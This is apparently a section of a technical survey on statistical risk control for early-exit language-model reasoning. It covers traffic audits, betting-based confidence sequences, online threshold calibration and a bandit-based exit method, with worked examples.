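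### Auditing live traffic

The operator cannot detect a rise in lost-correct risk from the served answers, because a model that stops early never produces the full-computation answer to compare them with. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend periodic audits that let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of requests with known correct answers. Without correct answers, the operator can measure how often the served answer differs from the full-computation answer, a rate that is never lower than the lost-correct risk. Requests that already ran to the end have no relative loss and need no second run, so auditing a random 2% of requests gives up about 2% of the savings.

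Repeated audits make false alarms more likely. If the operator runs a fresh test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of confidence bounds, one after each audited request, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator can check the bounds as often as they like and stop at any time.

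The betting method from earlier also produces confidence sequences, because a gambler in a fair game has probability at most δ of *ever* reaching 1/δ units. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses this method to audit labels. For each possible value, one gambler bets that the true value is higher and another bets that it is lower.

To monitor a single limit, one gambler is enough. The gambler bets that the risk is above α, and each audited request with loss ℓ multiplies their money by

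1 + ν(ℓ − α).

With α = 5% and a stake ν of 1.05, a lost answer roughly doubles the money and any other answer reduces it by about 5%. The operator raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 units. As long as the risk stays at or below 5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the risk is 10% from the start, the alarm comes after about 150 audited requests. It comes after about 30 if the risk is 22.6%, as it was when the static budget was moved from GSM8K to MATH-500.

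A long safe period slows this alarm down. After 1,000 audited requests at a risk of 3%, the gambler has almost no money left, and if the risk then rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 1,700 more audited requests to go off. The operator can solve this by restarting the game every month, but then each month carries a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses only a recent window of traffic. Its controller samples requests from the window at random, obtains their labels, and computes an upper bound on the current risk that remains valid however many labels it collects. When there are signs of drift, it can collect more.

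Choosing which requests to audit can also reduce the work an audit takes. *CELEUS* (2026) evaluates language models by sampling informative examples more often and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Auditors can check its test after every round, but the test assumes that the model was fixed before the evaluation examples were drawn, so a model update requires a new test.

An operator who adds the audited requests to the calibration set may want to recompute the threshold repeatedly. An ordinary high-probability guarantee covers one calibration. Hultberg and colleagues define a stronger guarantee for a growing calibration set: with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence has a true risk of at most α. Their definition also covers a test population that differs from the calibration population.

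### Updating the threshold while the system runs

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* combines the audit and the calibration. Its system switches between a fast model and a thinking model and needs no calibration set. At first it sends every request to the thinking model. Later it accepts the fast model's answer when the uncertainty is below a threshold u, but still runs the thinking model on a random share of these requests, such as one in ten.

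These random checks reveal losses that would otherwise stay hidden. A loss found in a one-in-ten check counts as 9 in the risk estimate because it represents ten similar requests, nine of which the system will answer with the fast model. For each candidate threshold u, a gambler bets that the risk is below the target. The system deploys the highest u for which this gambler and the gamblers at all more cautious thresholds each have at least 1/δ units. This is fixed-sequence testing with a betting test at each threshold, so the probability that the system ever accepts an unsafe threshold is at most δ.

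The guarantee therefore covers every moment of operation at once, but the system starts slowly. With a 5% target, a 5% failure probability and a constant check rate of one in ten, it needs about 540 requests without any loss before it can accept its first fast answer. The paper recommends more frequent checks at the beginning, which allow larger bets. With an 8% target, the system sent 19% of a set of open-ended requests to the thinking model and saved 41% of the tokens.

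The basic theorem assumes that requests are drawn independently from a fixed population, but the paper extends the method to changing traffic. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also runs one betting test for each threshold, for a language model that can answer or abstain. It divides time into epochs and restarts the tests in each, so evidence from an earlier epoch does not count towards a later one.

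Other online methods make no assumption about the traffic but promise less. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for prediction sets, adjusts the error level after each result. For an exit threshold, the same idea gives the update

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + γ(ℓ_t − α),

where γ is a small step size. A loss raises the threshold, and a request without a loss lowers it slightly. Adding up T of these updates shows that

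average loss = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁) / (γT).

When the threshold λ is above 1, every request runs through the full model and the relative loss is zero, so the threshold never rises above 1 + γ. With a target loss of α = 5%, a step size of γ = 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0.8, the average loss is at most 7.1% after 1,000 requests and 5.2% after 10,000, however the traffic changes.

This bound does not limit the loss in any particular period. A system that loses 1% of the answers on 9,000 requests and 41% on the next 1,000 has an average loss of 5%. The update also requires the loss on every request, and measuring that means always running the full computation, which saves no compute. Running it on only a random sample of requests avoids this problem, but the equation then holds only for the estimated losses, which vary more than the true losses.

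Changing the rule can also change the data the system observes. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) studies this kind of feedback. One of its baselines, Rolling Risk Control, uses adaptive conformal inference, and another reweights past losses to account for policy changes.

Some methods need neither labels nor full-depth checks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) runs a betting test within each reasoning chain and stops when the confidence signal has built up enough evidence. This limits false alarms within one chain, however often the system checks the signal. But what counts as a false alarm depends on how the signal behaves, so the limit does not directly bound the share of lost answers.

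UAT, the method in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, chooses among ten candidate thresholds using a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. For each input, it picks the threshold with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that favours thresholds it has rarely tried. The reward is the model's confidence multiplied by a reliability score, minus a penalty for each layer used. A small network trained in advance on labelled data supplies the reliability score, so UAT needs no labels while it runs.

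UAT's theorem is much weaker than a distribution-free guarantee. It bounds the average risk over many requests by the risk of the best threshold plus a tolerance ε, and only if the reliability score accurately estimates the chance of a correct answer. The proof also assumes that each threshold has a fixed average reward, which changing traffic would violate. If a shift makes the score overestimate reliability, UAT will learn to select unsafe thresholds, and it cannot detect the mistake without labels.

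The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. On the noisiest images, UAT's captions scored 125.5 on a standard quality measure, compared with 128.6 for the full model and 116.9 for Jazbec and colleagues' method. UAT was also faster than Jazbec and colleagues' method. On dialogue summaries, where the target for the performance gap was 1%, UAT's measured gap was 1.5%, compared with 4.2% for Jazbec and colleagues' method.
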